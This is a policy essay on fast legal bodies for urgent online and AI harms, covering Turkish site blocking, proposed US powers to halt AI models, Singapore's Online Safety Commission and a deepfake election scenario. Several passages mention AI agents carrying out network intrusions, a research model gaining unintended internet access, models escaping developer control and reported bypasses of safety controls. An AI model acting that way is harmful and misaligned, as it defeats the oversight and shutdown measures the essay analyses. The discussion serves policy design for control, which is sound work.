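The best evidence supports review by an independent judge, because such judges have refused governments. Their independence depends on who appoints them and who hears the appeal. Turkish judges can restrain blocking when they choose to. In December 2025 one of them blocked the whole of Armut.com, a services marketplace, over a single advertisement for an unlicensed ambulance, then lifted the block five days later, ruling that blocking one page would have been enough. Regional appeal courts have also overturned some civil orders against news sites, though only after weeks or months. But only about one in 200 of the 232,441 domains blocked in Turkey in 2025 involved a decision by a judge or prosecutor, according to the Freedom of Expression Association. The regulator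 alone blocked 196,570, most of them betting sites.

Publishing orders lets outsiders discover abuse, and without it nobody can judge the other safeguards. However, it has not obviously stopped any government from issuing abusive orders. Turkish authorities have never published blocking statistics, according to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Introduction*, and its researchers could not find the orders for 606 of the 985 accounts blocked in spring 2025. An account holder who cannot find the order cannot tell which judge to object to.

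A narrow definition helps only if judges respect it. Turkish military police often asked for blocks on security grounds, but judges approved them under the article on personal reputation. Courts in France and California took the wording seriously and decided the cases on it.

Cross-party appointment has the weakest evidence behind it. It can stop one party from controlling the body, but established parties may share an interest in keeping a newcomer out. Georgescu ran without a party, and those who had chosen the judges had no reason to protect him.

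Automatic expiry is easy to add, and it forces officials to decide again when the emergency is over. Turkey's block on Wikipedia, by contrast, began in April 2017 and lasted more than two and a half years, until the Constitutional Court ended it. But expiry does little against a government that is willing to issue new orders. Turkish judges, often a different one each time, blocked 62 addresses used by the left-wing news site Sendika.org, which moved to a new address after each block.

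## Could such a body halt a dangerous model or an AI agent causing damage?

A government that wrongly suspends an AI model takes a tool away from every hospital and software company that relies on it, often with no replacement ready the next morning, whereas a court that wrongly removes a video deprives one person of an audience. The evidence for suspending a model is also usually weaker. A judge can watch a disputed video, but would have to estimate how likely it is that a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack next month, and the developer holds the test results needed to make that estimate.

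A body that considers a model dangerous has to act before the developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. While the developer keeps them on its own servers, it can stop the model for everyone. Once it has published them, an order can end further downloads but cannot remove the copies already on other people's computers.

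An AI agent that is already causing damage is easier to judge than a dangerous model. The court does not have to predict the harm, because the victim can point to an intruder in her network, and stopping one agent inconveniences only one operator. But the agent may finish before the court has opened the case.

### What governments can do today

On 12 June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a special licence to distribute two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world or to share them with non-citizens, according to Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality.

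The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Lutnick most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

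A federal official can already halt a major model within a day, but outsiders could not tell whether this halt was justified. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, policy analysts who favour light regulation, warned that unexplained orders will make companies delay new models, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

The table compares the powers in force in December 2026.

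| Power | Who decides | What they must show | How fast | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Secretary | A weapons or national security concern, which may stay secret | Same day | Very limited: the statute excludes most ordinary court review |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | That a restriction or recall is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline; normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond | EU courts; the measure stays in force unless they suspend it |
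| EU AI Act, other AI systems | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | A risk to health, safety or rights, and a breach of the Act | Up to 15 working days to correct the breach, then a provisional ban | National or EU courts |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A court, if the attorney general sues | A breach of duties such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents | Fines only, with no emergency power to halt a model | Ordinary appeal |
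| General state law, such as consumer protection | A judge | The usual test for an injunction | Hours or days in an emergency | Ordinary appeal |

The Commission's power over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a date the July amendments did not change. Oddly, Article 93 of the Act sets a looser test for a recall, the most drastic step, than for safety measures. The Commission can demand safety measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall if it finds one necessary and appropriate. The EU courts would still expect good evidence, because every measure must be proportionate. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

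The power over other AI systems is limited. An authority has to find a breach before it can order a correction, and until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, a dangerous system may not be breaking any rule that applies. Even when there is a breach, the 15 working days (three weeks) allowed for correction suit a faulty hiring tool better than an AI agent inside a power company's network.

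### Two designs before Congress

Congress is considering two ways to replace the improvised letter. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic had been privately circulating a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

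Both apply only when there is an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, but they differ in who acts first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first let the company respond and fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The provisional order can last 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

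Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators who had examined the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft also bars every other agency or official from suspending a model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, a secretary who expected to lose in court could instead send another letter like the one in June.

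### The case for a judge, and against

Anthropic had good reason to want court review. In February 2026 the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A government that can shut down a company's main product without giving reasons can also threaten to do so over a contract or a political quarrel, and when it only makes a threat, there is no order to appeal. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in court review, but so would any competitor that fell out with a future administration.

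Going to a judge first need not be slow. Cimino compared Anthropic's draft bill to how American law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Under the workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary asks a court to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls this acting first and arguing later "with a fig leaf". The remark supports Anthropic's side more than he intends, because it means that involving a judge can delay action by only a few hours.

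Hashim's better argument is that a judge's hesitation is more dangerous with an AI model than with a factory. A factory accident harms a limited number of people, and a factory closed needlessly can reopen, but a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control may be impossible to get back. Commerce would also know little beyond what the developer and its chosen evaluator had reported, yet it would have to prove its case to a judge who owed neither of them any deference. Hashim adds that the draft lets evaluators certify themselves, so their reports might not be reliable.

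Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm a blocking order would do, but not the harm of refusing one. The drafting is lopsided, but the omission may matter less than he suggests, because a judge would reach that stage only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and would be unlikely to overlook it. The burden of proof is the bigger obstacle, since a judge who must find that disaster is likely would not act on the 6% chance that justified a suspension under Posner's formula.

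The FRONTIER Act has the opposite fault, because it keeps judges out for too long. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the company asks for a hearing the same day. An officer chosen by the Secretary may hold the hearing, and the Secretary has until 31 March to decide. Until there is a final order, the company can sue only on the grounds that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary issues a final order, the company can sue on other grounds, but the court has another ten days just to set a timetable. Otherwise, the provisional order lapses by 7 April. The model will have been off for up to 37 days, and a court may never review whether the facts justified the order.

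The bill also requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days, but the public might again have to rely on the company's announcement. One clause improves on June by making the bill the only route by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official used another route. An official could still try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from China.

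On balance, letting the government act first seems right when a model may be escaping control, provided someone independent reviews the order within days. Neither text offers that combination.

Both also set a very high threshold for halting a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the government could halt the model only if it found a risk of deaths or damage on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the government as able to see a lot but act only on large events. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer might therefore have led to reports but no order to halt a model.

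A third bill, which has a lower threshold for a shutdown, was introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control, even one that had harmed nobody. But the incident must already have happened, and outside "structured testing". That exclusion might cover the summer's intrusions, which began inside security tests. The government could answer that a test connected to the real internet by mistake was not controlled, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. This question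 should be settled in advance so that lawyers do not have to argue about it while an agent is running.

### Ten days for a share, five for an airline

Other American regulators have long been able to act first and face review afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, without a hearing, if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. That standard is very loose, but the short limit makes it tolerable. The SEC used to get around the limit by issuing one suspension after another, in one case for more than a year. The Supreme Court ended this in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), holding that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar rule for provisional orders.

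However, a short order can have lasting effects. After a trading suspension, brokers who trade shares outside the main exchanges usually cannot publish prices again until one of them has filed new information about the company. A suspended AI model may also lose customers to competitors before it returns.

Aviation offers a better model of review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate if it decides that safety requires doing so. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must rule on that question within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days.

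| Power | How long the first order lasts | First review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trading suspension | 10 business days | No fixed deadline | The SEC itself |
| FAA emergency suspension of a certificate | Until the appeal ends, unless the Board finds no emergency | Within 5 days of a request | A separate agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days | Within 30 days of a request | The Commerce Secretary |
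| AI Kill Switch Act | No stated limit | Within 5 days of a request | The Homeland Security Secretary |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines as the aviation rule, 48 hours and five days, but sends the company's request back to the official who gave the order. If that official does not answer in time, the company loses. The company can also petition a federal appeals court, which has no deadline.

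The FAA can ground aircraft too. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 planes with the same kind of panel and let other 737s keep flying. Nobody knew the cause yet, but the FAA knew which planes shared the part. It later let each plane return to service once the plane had passed an inspection. An AI regulator could rarely tell so easily which products to halt. Many products may run on one model, and a weakness in the model's safeguards may affect all of them or only those that give the model certain tools.

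### How quickly a company can stop

How quickly a legal order can stop a model depends on the controls used to carry it out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

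In the Claude intrusion with 1,881 actions, the agent acted about once every 19 to 65 seconds, depending on how long the run lasted. At that pace, a halt within 35 seconds would have allowed at most about two more actions, while a court that took 24 hours to decide would have allowed between 1,300 and 4,500. Almost all of the delay in stopping an agent would therefore come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

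The 35-second figure covers only jobs that OpenAI's own system controls, and it is counted from when somebody gives the order. A program that the agent has already installed on another company's server will keep running. OpenAI's switch also can't stop an agent built on published weights, which may run on a rented computer that only the cloud company can turn off.

The 11-day pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most important research and survive. It is weaker evidence about halting a public service, because it covered training and evaluation. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's shutdown in June, which also shows how crude a halt can be when a company cannot separate the users an order covers from everyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to cut off a single account or pattern of use, and would have the government verify afterwards that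 they had obeyed. Even a country that wants judges to make every decision could adopt the requirement to build this ability, since any order will work better if providers already have it.

### From saved logs to a full stop

A body that can only suspend a model or do nothing will make worse mistakes than one with milder options. The table ranks four orders from mild to severe.

| Order | What it achieves | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Evidence that should be enough |
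|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs, weights and settings | Stops nothing, but saves the proof | The developer, slightly | One credible complaint |
| Disable a feature, or return to an earlier version | Ends one dangerous use | People who use that feature | Repeated tests in which a safeguard fails |
| Cut an agent's access to accounts, tools and networks | Ends further damage by that agent | Its operator, who may lose a whole business process | The victim's records match the agent's activity |
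| Suspend the service | Ends all use on the developer's servers | Every user | Signs of grave danger that no narrower order can contain |

The two middle orders, disabling a feature and cutting off an agent, could be ranked either way. Disabling a feature affects more people, but cutting off an agent may do more harm to the one operator who depends on it. If an agent handles a hospital's bookings, a person or backup system needs to be ready to take over before the agent is cut off, unless the agent is harming the hospital itself.

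Milder orders are most useful when the danger is grave but unlikely. In the earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, refusing to suspend it was slightly better, with an expected loss of 50 against 57. Now suppose that disabling one feature would prevent 80% of the 1,000 units of harm and would cost 10 units if the model was safe. The expected loss falls to

0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5.

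On these invented numbers, disabling the feature is the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 1.2% and 20%. The judge therefore does not need to determine whether the chance is 5% or 6%, which decided the case when suspension was the only option. Above 20%, full suspension is better because disabling the feature would leave a fifth of the danger in place.

How much harm a narrow order prevents depends on knowing which feature causes it. If a model can do the same harm through its ordinary chat window, disabling its web browser will prevent far less than 80% of that harm. The developer is most likely to know which feature matters, but it has a reason to recommend the cheapest fix. A narrow order should therefore last only a few days and require outside testers to check whether it has worked. If it has not, suspension should be the next step.

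None of these orders is fully effective once a model's weights are published. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because its orders cover later versions of a model, including altered copies and new models trained largely on the original's outputs. But the orders bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone who downloaded the weights and works alone could keep using them.

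## How could a standing body for urgent AI harms be built?

Governments will rarely need to halt an AI model, but people report faked pictures and recordings every day. A body that handles those complaints needs staff on duty, a choice of mild and severe orders, and a quick way to correct its own mistakes. Singapore has built much of this in its Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026 with 40 staff and can give binding orders, called directions, without going to court.

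### Singapore's commission

Victims, parents of child victims and anyone with a victim's written permission can complain for free, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). Victims of intimate-image abuse, child abuse imagery or doxxing (publishing someone's identity details to harm them) can go straight to the commission. Victims of harassment or stalking must first report it to the platform and give it 24 hours to respond adequately. The wait lets platforms settle easy cases without involving the commission's small staff, but a post can reach most of its audience in that time.

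The commissioner can act on "reason to suspect" that a harm has occurred. The table gives the main directions and orders listed by the Ministry of Law.

| Recipient | What the commission can order |
|---|---|
| Person who posted | Make the material inaccessible in Singapore; refrain from similar conduct |
| Group administrator | The same kinds of order, plus restrict an account, post a notice about past abuse, or close the group |
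| Any platform | Block material or restrict an account |
| Six large platforms, including Facebook, X and TikTok | Also block identical copies or a whole class of posts, restrict the offender's new accounts, and reduce a class of posts' reach |
| Internet providers and app stores | Block a site or remove an app, if an administrator or platform has disobeyed |

In *Speech by Andre Low On Evidence, fairness, and judicial oversight*, the opposition politician Low (2025) told parliament that the threshold for issuing directions was too low. He wanted "reasonable grounds to believe", the standard that British law sets for enforcement, but the government kept its own wording. The real mistake is probably using a single threshold for every direction. Suspicion can justify a label that lasts a day, because such a label does little harm if it is wrong, but it is a poor reason to ban someone's account.

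Low also pointed out that the commissioner does not have to hear from anyone before giving a direction. The commission could order a platform to show a man's posts to fewer people without his knowing, which Low called a shadow ban. Reducing reach is a useful step between labelling a post and removing it, and the commission could keep this power but tell the poster when it is used.

Someone who disagrees with a decision has 14 days to ask the commissioner to reconsider it, and then another 14 days to appeal to an independent panel for a fee of S$200. The person who posted the material can do this even if the direction went to the platform. The two 14-day limits apply to the person objecting, not to the commissioner's or the panel's response. The minister for digital development appointed the panel's six members: two law deans, two communications researchers, a psychiatrist and a psychologist.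 None of their official profiles mentions expertise in image or audio forensics. Low objected that the bill made the panel's decision final, and proposed a limited appeal to the High Court.

The law minister, Tong, stressed in *Closing speech by Minister for Law* that this law does not make the harm itself a crime. An individual who commits the crime of ignoring a direction risks a fine of up to S$20,000 and a year in prison, and a company risks a fine of up to S$500,000, plus up to S$50,000 for each further day after conviction, according to Viet Nam News' *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill*.

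Giving the commission false information is also an offence, according to the Ministry of Law's *Proposed New Law to Empower Victims of Online Harms*. The American Take It Down Act has no such penalty. If someone persistently files vexatious reports, the commissioner can refuse to consider their reports for up to three years, and they cannot appeal, according to LawPlayer's copy of section 25. The ban could block a genuine report from someone who had earlier filed trivial ones.

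The commission began with five of the law's 13 harms. One of them, intimate-image abuse, covers images that are "real or generated", so a woman can report a nude deepfake. The commission does not yet handle the wider category for deepfakes, "inauthentic material abuse". *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam* defines this as a false or misleading depiction that is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe and is likely to cause distress or humiliation. A teacher whose cloned voice seems to insult his pupils can therefore complain today only if the clip also counts as harassment or another of the first five harms. A separate 2024 law bans deepfakes of candidates during Singapore's election campaigns.

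All the listed directions concern posts, accounts, groups and sites. The commission could make X block each picture that Grok produced of a Singaporean woman, but none of the directions would let it order xAI to repair Grok, as the Amsterdam court in effect did. A body for AI harms would need that power, and it should also be able to act against the state. The Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025) excluded public agencies from its definitions of posters, administrators and platforms, so the commission could not have ordered a ministry to take down its own deepfake.

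### Five hundred reports and no stopwatch

The commission received about 200 reports in its first month (Koh, 2026, *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases*) and more than 500 in its first two months, or about eight a day (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*). In one case it ordered a pornography site to remove an intimate recording, and the site complied. In another, a platform removed the phone numbers and photographs of two children and suspended the accounts that had posted them. Zachariah also interviewed the commissioner, Francis Ng, about a case of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) that involved AI. The published totals do not show how many reports involve AI.

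Sources differ on which reports the success rate covers. AsiaOne's *'It's not a numbers thing'* (2026) says more than 90% of "eligible" reports were resolved, while Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, applies the same percentage to reports "referred to platforms". If, for example, 300 of 500 reports were referred, 90% would be 270, or 54% of all reports. "Resolved" could also mean anything from removing a picture to closing a file.

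No figure for the commission's speed has appeared. Lee and Koh (2026), in *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims*, reported that the law sets no deadline for it to act, though Ng promised to deal with cases as quickly as possible. The deadlines of 6, 24 and 48 hours that Singapore often cites bind 12 large platforms, not the commission. They apply when a victim sends a platform a formal notice, which she must do before she can sue it for failing to act.

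On 23 September, Tong said that even one extra hour online "can sometimes matter a lot" (Chee, 2026, *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms*). At the same event, he said that resolving cases faster was not the measure of success, because the commission should aim to prevent them. The commission can aim for prevention and still publish how long its typical and slowest cases take. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether it decides cases in hours, days or weeks.

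### Australia and the limits of a worldwide order

Singapore's government studied Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator set up in 2015, before designing its own. Apparently in its early days, the Australian office resolved 92 complaints of serious cyberbullying and got the material removed within eight hours, according to OHPI, an Australian group that campaigns against online hate. The cases were few, and the platforms mostly cooperated. The office can now order a platform to remove material, usually within 24 hours, and it has since had disputes with some who refused.

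On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney. The next day the commissioner ordered X to remove 65 links to the video. X hid the posts from users in Australia, but anyone there could still see them by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. On 22 April the Federal Court made an interim order requiring X to hide the posts worldwide.

Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend that order on 13 May. The law required X to take reasonable steps, and he did not think a worldwide ban was reasonable, because it would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could watch. He also expected other countries to ignore such an order. X had kept the video up abroad throughout the three weeks the interim order lasted, and the commissioner dropped the case in June. Singapore avoids this problem by ordering the material blocked only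 within Singapore, but a victim's relatives overseas can then still see her pictures.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada has gone further. It works mainly online and has heard claims about intimate images since January 2024. In September 2025 it ordered X to pay C$100,000 because X had hidden a person's intimate image only from users in Canada. X challenged the order, and it is unclear how that ended. The order can be reconciled with the result on attack footage, because such footage is lawful news in much of the world, whereas hardly any country protects the publication of a stranger's nude picture. A new body should probably claim worldwide reach for intimate images and very little else.

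The Australian office has also made mistakes, and correcting them has been slow. In March 2024 it ordered X to remove a post in which the Canadian campaigner Chris Elston insulted a transgender man. A tribunal cancelled the order about 15 months later because it was not satisfied that the post was meant to cause serious harm. Punishing people who disobey has taken even longer. Anthony Rotondo posted sexual deepfakes of well-known Australian women and ignored the commissioner's notices. He received a penalty of A$343,500 in September 2025, nearly two years after the commissioner sued him.

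### Builders pay now and argue later

Under a 1996 British law, either side of most commercial construction contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator, often a surveyor, engineer or lawyer, must decide within 28 days of receiving the case. The side that brought the case can extend this by up to 14 days, and any longer extension needs both sides' agreement. The decision is sometimes wrong, but it binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it, and the loser must pay even if it intends to sue.

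Courts enforce these decisions even when they are plainly wrong. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator miscalculated and ordered a contractor to pay its subcontractor about £208,000. Without the error, the subcontractor would have owed the contractor money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was valid because the adjudicator had answered the right question, even though his answer was wrong. It delayed the payment only because the subcontractor was insolvent and could not have repaid it.

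Adjudications are private, so nobody knows exactly how often a later decision reverses one. In King's College London surveys of the industry, most respondents said that fewer than 5% of the decisions they saw went on to a full rehearing by a court or arbitrator. When a winner goes to court to get paid, judges refuse enforcement in perhaps a fifth of reported cases, mostly because the adjudicator had no authority over the dispute or had treated one side unfairly. The low rate of rehearings does not mean that 95% of decisions are right, since a trial can cost more than the sum in dispute and many losers probably pay because they cannot afford one.

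The system is unfair to the responding side, because the side that starts a dispute can spend months preparing it while the other may have a week or two to answer. Builders call this an ambush. In an AI case, a campaign could do the same by holding a complaint until its opponent's staff had gone home for the weekend.

### A medal in 24 hours

The Court of Arbitration for Sport, based in Switzerland, sends a temporary division to each Olympic Games. Its arbitrators must decide within 24 hours of an application, though the deadline can be extended in exceptional cases. Athletes accept its authority when they sign up for the Games. The organisers control the entry lists and the medals, so they can carry out a ruling at once. The losing party can challenge a ruling in Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, but only on narrow grounds such as an unfair procedure. Across Swiss international arbitration,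 well under a tenth of such challenges succeed.

One of those rare successes concerned a fact that a video could have settled. At the Paris Games on 5 August 2024, the American gymnast Jordan Chiles moved to third after her coach challenged her score. Five days later the sports court took the bronze medal away because the official record put the challenge four seconds past the one-minute limit. USA Gymnastics then produced video that it said showed the coach challenging after 47 seconds, but the sports court said its rules did not let it reopen the case. The Americans also complained that the court had sent its early messages to the wrong email addresses, leaving them little time to find evidence. In January 2026, nearly 18 months after the final, the Swiss court sent the case back for the arbitrators to consider the recording.

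A provisional ruling can harm other people. In February 2022 the division let the Russian skater Kamila Valieva compete in Beijing despite a failed drug test, without deciding whether she had broken the doping rules. She was disqualified after a full hearing almost two years later, and the American team did not receive its gold medals until August 2024.

People accept these rough decisions for reasons that mostly don't apply to a disputed recording. A builder who wins a full trial gets the money back if the other company is still solvent. An athlete can't rerun a final, but she agreed in advance to the court, and a ruling a month later would be useless. Voters have made no such agreement, an anonymous uploader may not know about the case, and neither can get back the last day of a campaign. A fast body for election fakes should therefore start with a weaker order than a construction adjudicator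 or sports arbitrator would make, and review it much sooner.

### Proposals for a tribunal

Most published proposals are about online speech in general, not AI. In 2012 New Zealand's Law Commission recommended a Communications Tribunal that could quickly and cheaply order people to take down harmful messages. The government accepted most of the scheme but gave the job to the ordinary District Court, with a separate agency to try mediation first. That saved the cost of a new institution, but urgent complaints would share judges and staff with the court's other cases.

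The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, a panel of public figures convened by a think tank, made a broader proposal in 2021 for an online tribunal to hear disputes about posts and a quick process for removing content that threatened someone with imminent harm. A later government bill would have set up a digital safety commission and required platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 24 hours. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

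*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, makes the best-known case against reviewing moderation decisions one by one. It argues that platforms make so many automated decisions that individual review fixes very little, and that regulators should examine the systems that make them. She is right about most moderation. At eight reports a day, Singapore's commission cannot oversee everything in people's feeds. But her argument is weaker for a fake that appears two days before a vote, when one decision may matter more than the platform's average error rate. A tribunal can also help fix platforms' systems if it publishes its cases, because the same faulty reporting form or filter will appear in many of them.

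Another objection is that victims won't use such a body. In a 2024 survey, eight in ten people who had reported harmful content to Singapore's largest social media services had trouble with the reporting process, according to MDDI's *New Agency for Online Safety and Assurance*. The Tech for Good Institute's *Online Harms, Part II* describes a woman who considered legal action over her intimate photographs but feared it would expose her identity. A tribunal would not have helped her unless it let her complain under a pseudonym.

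### Forty hours before a vote

Suppose a country has built such a body, with judges chosen through a cross-party process and on duty around the clock during campaigns. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, an anonymous account posts a 50-second recording in which Dana Holt, a candidate for mayor, seems to offer a builder planning permission in return for a donation. Polls open at 8 a.m. on Sunday.

| Hour | Step | Tried before? |
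|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holt files a sworn complaint | Tested: several election courts limit who may complain, and English courts demand full disclosure |
| 3 | The platform saves the file and notifies the uploader, who may stay anonymous | Partly: American copyright law gives uploaders a reply, but over weeks |
| 4 | One judge orders a label and stops the platform from recommending the clip | Label tested in Singapore; a limit on reach that the uploader knows about is untested |
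| 4–16 | Two laboratories under contract examine the file | Partly: expert groups do this for journalists, without a fixed deadline |
| 16 | Hearing by video, with a lawyer who speaks for the voters | Fast hearings tested at the Olympics; the voters' lawyer is untested |
| 18 | The judge blocks the clip, lifts the label or changes nothing, and publishes reasons | Blocking tested in Brazil; same-day reasons vary |
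| 32 | Three other judges confirm the block, or it ends | Separate review tested in aviation, over five days; 14 hours is untested |
| 40 | Polls open | |
| 30 days after the vote | The block ends unless an ordinary court renews it | Expiry tested in Singapore and American courts, on other timetables |
| 6 months after the vote | Outside researchers audit the decisions | Apparently untested |

To file, Holt has to give a specific reason for doubting the recording and disclose anything that weakens her case. She admits she phoned the builder that week but says they never discussed planning. If she lies, she commits an offence, as she would in Singapore. She also promises to compensate the uploader, up to a modest cap, if the order proves wrong.

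*Notice.* The platform must confirm that the uploader's account has received the message, because the gymnastics case showed that sending it is not enough. The uploader has until 8 a.m. on Saturday to reply through the platform. A whistleblower could send the original file or explain how she got it, without giving Holt her name. Silence counts only slightly against an uploader, because they may be asleep.

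*The label.* At hour 4 the judge knows almost nothing and puts the chance of a fake at 50%. With the harm figures from the earlier deepfake example, including the voters' loss of a genuine recording, and P as the chance of a fake, the expected losses are:

- leave the clip alone: 100 × P
- label it: 50 × P + 20 × (1 − P)
- remove it: 160 × (1 − P)

When P is 50%, these come to 50, 35 and 80, so the judge orders the label. On these numbers, a label is the best choice whenever P is between about 29% and 74%, so a rough guess at P is often enough. The wording should be neutral: the candidate disputes the recording, and the court has not decided whether it is real. The platform also stops recommending the clip but leaves it available to anyone who has the link or searches for it.

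Acting at hour 4 matters more than being certain at hour 18. Suppose new listeners arrive at an exponentially declining rate, with 90% of the clip's audience reached in 30 hours, as on Facebook in 2021. About 26% of the audience has then heard the clip by hour 4, and about 75% by hour 18. The early label therefore reaches up to three-quarters of the eventual audience, while removal on Saturday morning affects only the last quarter. The limit on recommendations should slow the spread and improve both figures, though by how much is unknown.

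*The evidence.* By Saturday morning, one laboratory still cannot tell whether the clip is fake. The other has found a March interview in which Holt says three of the same sentences, with the same pauses between words. The uploader has not replied. At the hearing, the voters' lawyer asks whether Holt might simply have repeated herself, and the analyst answers that people do not repeat their pauses to within a hundredth of a second.

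*The block.* The judge now puts the chance of a fake at 90%. The expected loss is now 90 for leaving the clip alone, 47 for labelling it and 16 for blocking it, so at hour 18 she orders the platform to block the clip and identical copies, but not news reports that play part of it to explain the dispute. If neither laboratory had been able to tell whether the clip was fake, her estimate would have stayed near 50% and she would have kept the label. If the uploader had produced the original recording from the builder's phone, she would have lifted the label and ordered the platform to recommend the clip normally again.

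A second panel of three judges who have not seen the case meets at 10 p.m. on Saturday and has until midnight to confirm the block. If the judges disagree with it or run out of time, the clip returns with its label eight hours before the polls open. This default is risky because a slow panel could release a convincing fake on the morning of the vote, although the label limits the damage. But the opposite default would let the first judge keep a genuine recording blocked until after the vote whenever her colleagues were busy. Even a clip that returns will have been missing for 14 hours of the last full day before the vote, and no ruling can restore that time.

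*Publication.* As soon as the body makes an order, it posts the order online with its reasons and a hash of the file. It names Holt, who is a public figure, but not the uploader. In a case about intimate images it would name nobody. Publication also helps in encrypted chats, where no platform can label the clip. A voter who receives the clip there can search for the ruling or get it from a friend.

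*The audit.* Six months later, researchers whom the judges did not choose re-examine every case from the campaign, including complaints that the body refused. Suppose there were 200 cases, and the researchers can establish the truth in 170. They find that the body was wrong in 17 of those, an error rate of 10%. With the other 30 unsolved, the rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 8.5% (if the body got every unsolved case right) to 23.5% (if it got every one wrong). The researchers should publish that range and count wrongful blocks separately from missed fakes, because a body that errs equally often in each direction needs different changes from one that errs mostly in favour of politicians.

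The body would need many judges for a few weeks at a time. If 200 complaints arrived in the last week of a campaign and each took a judge three hours, not counting any review, the body would need nine judges working ten-hour days. A caseload like that of Brazil's first round in 2026 would occupy about 400 judges for a week. Most countries will see far fewer cases, but a fast body could be overwhelmed just before the vote if every campaign brought its grievances there. It would need a duty officer to reject complaints that involve no specific recording, and perhaps a small filing fee for campaigns, with private victims exempt.
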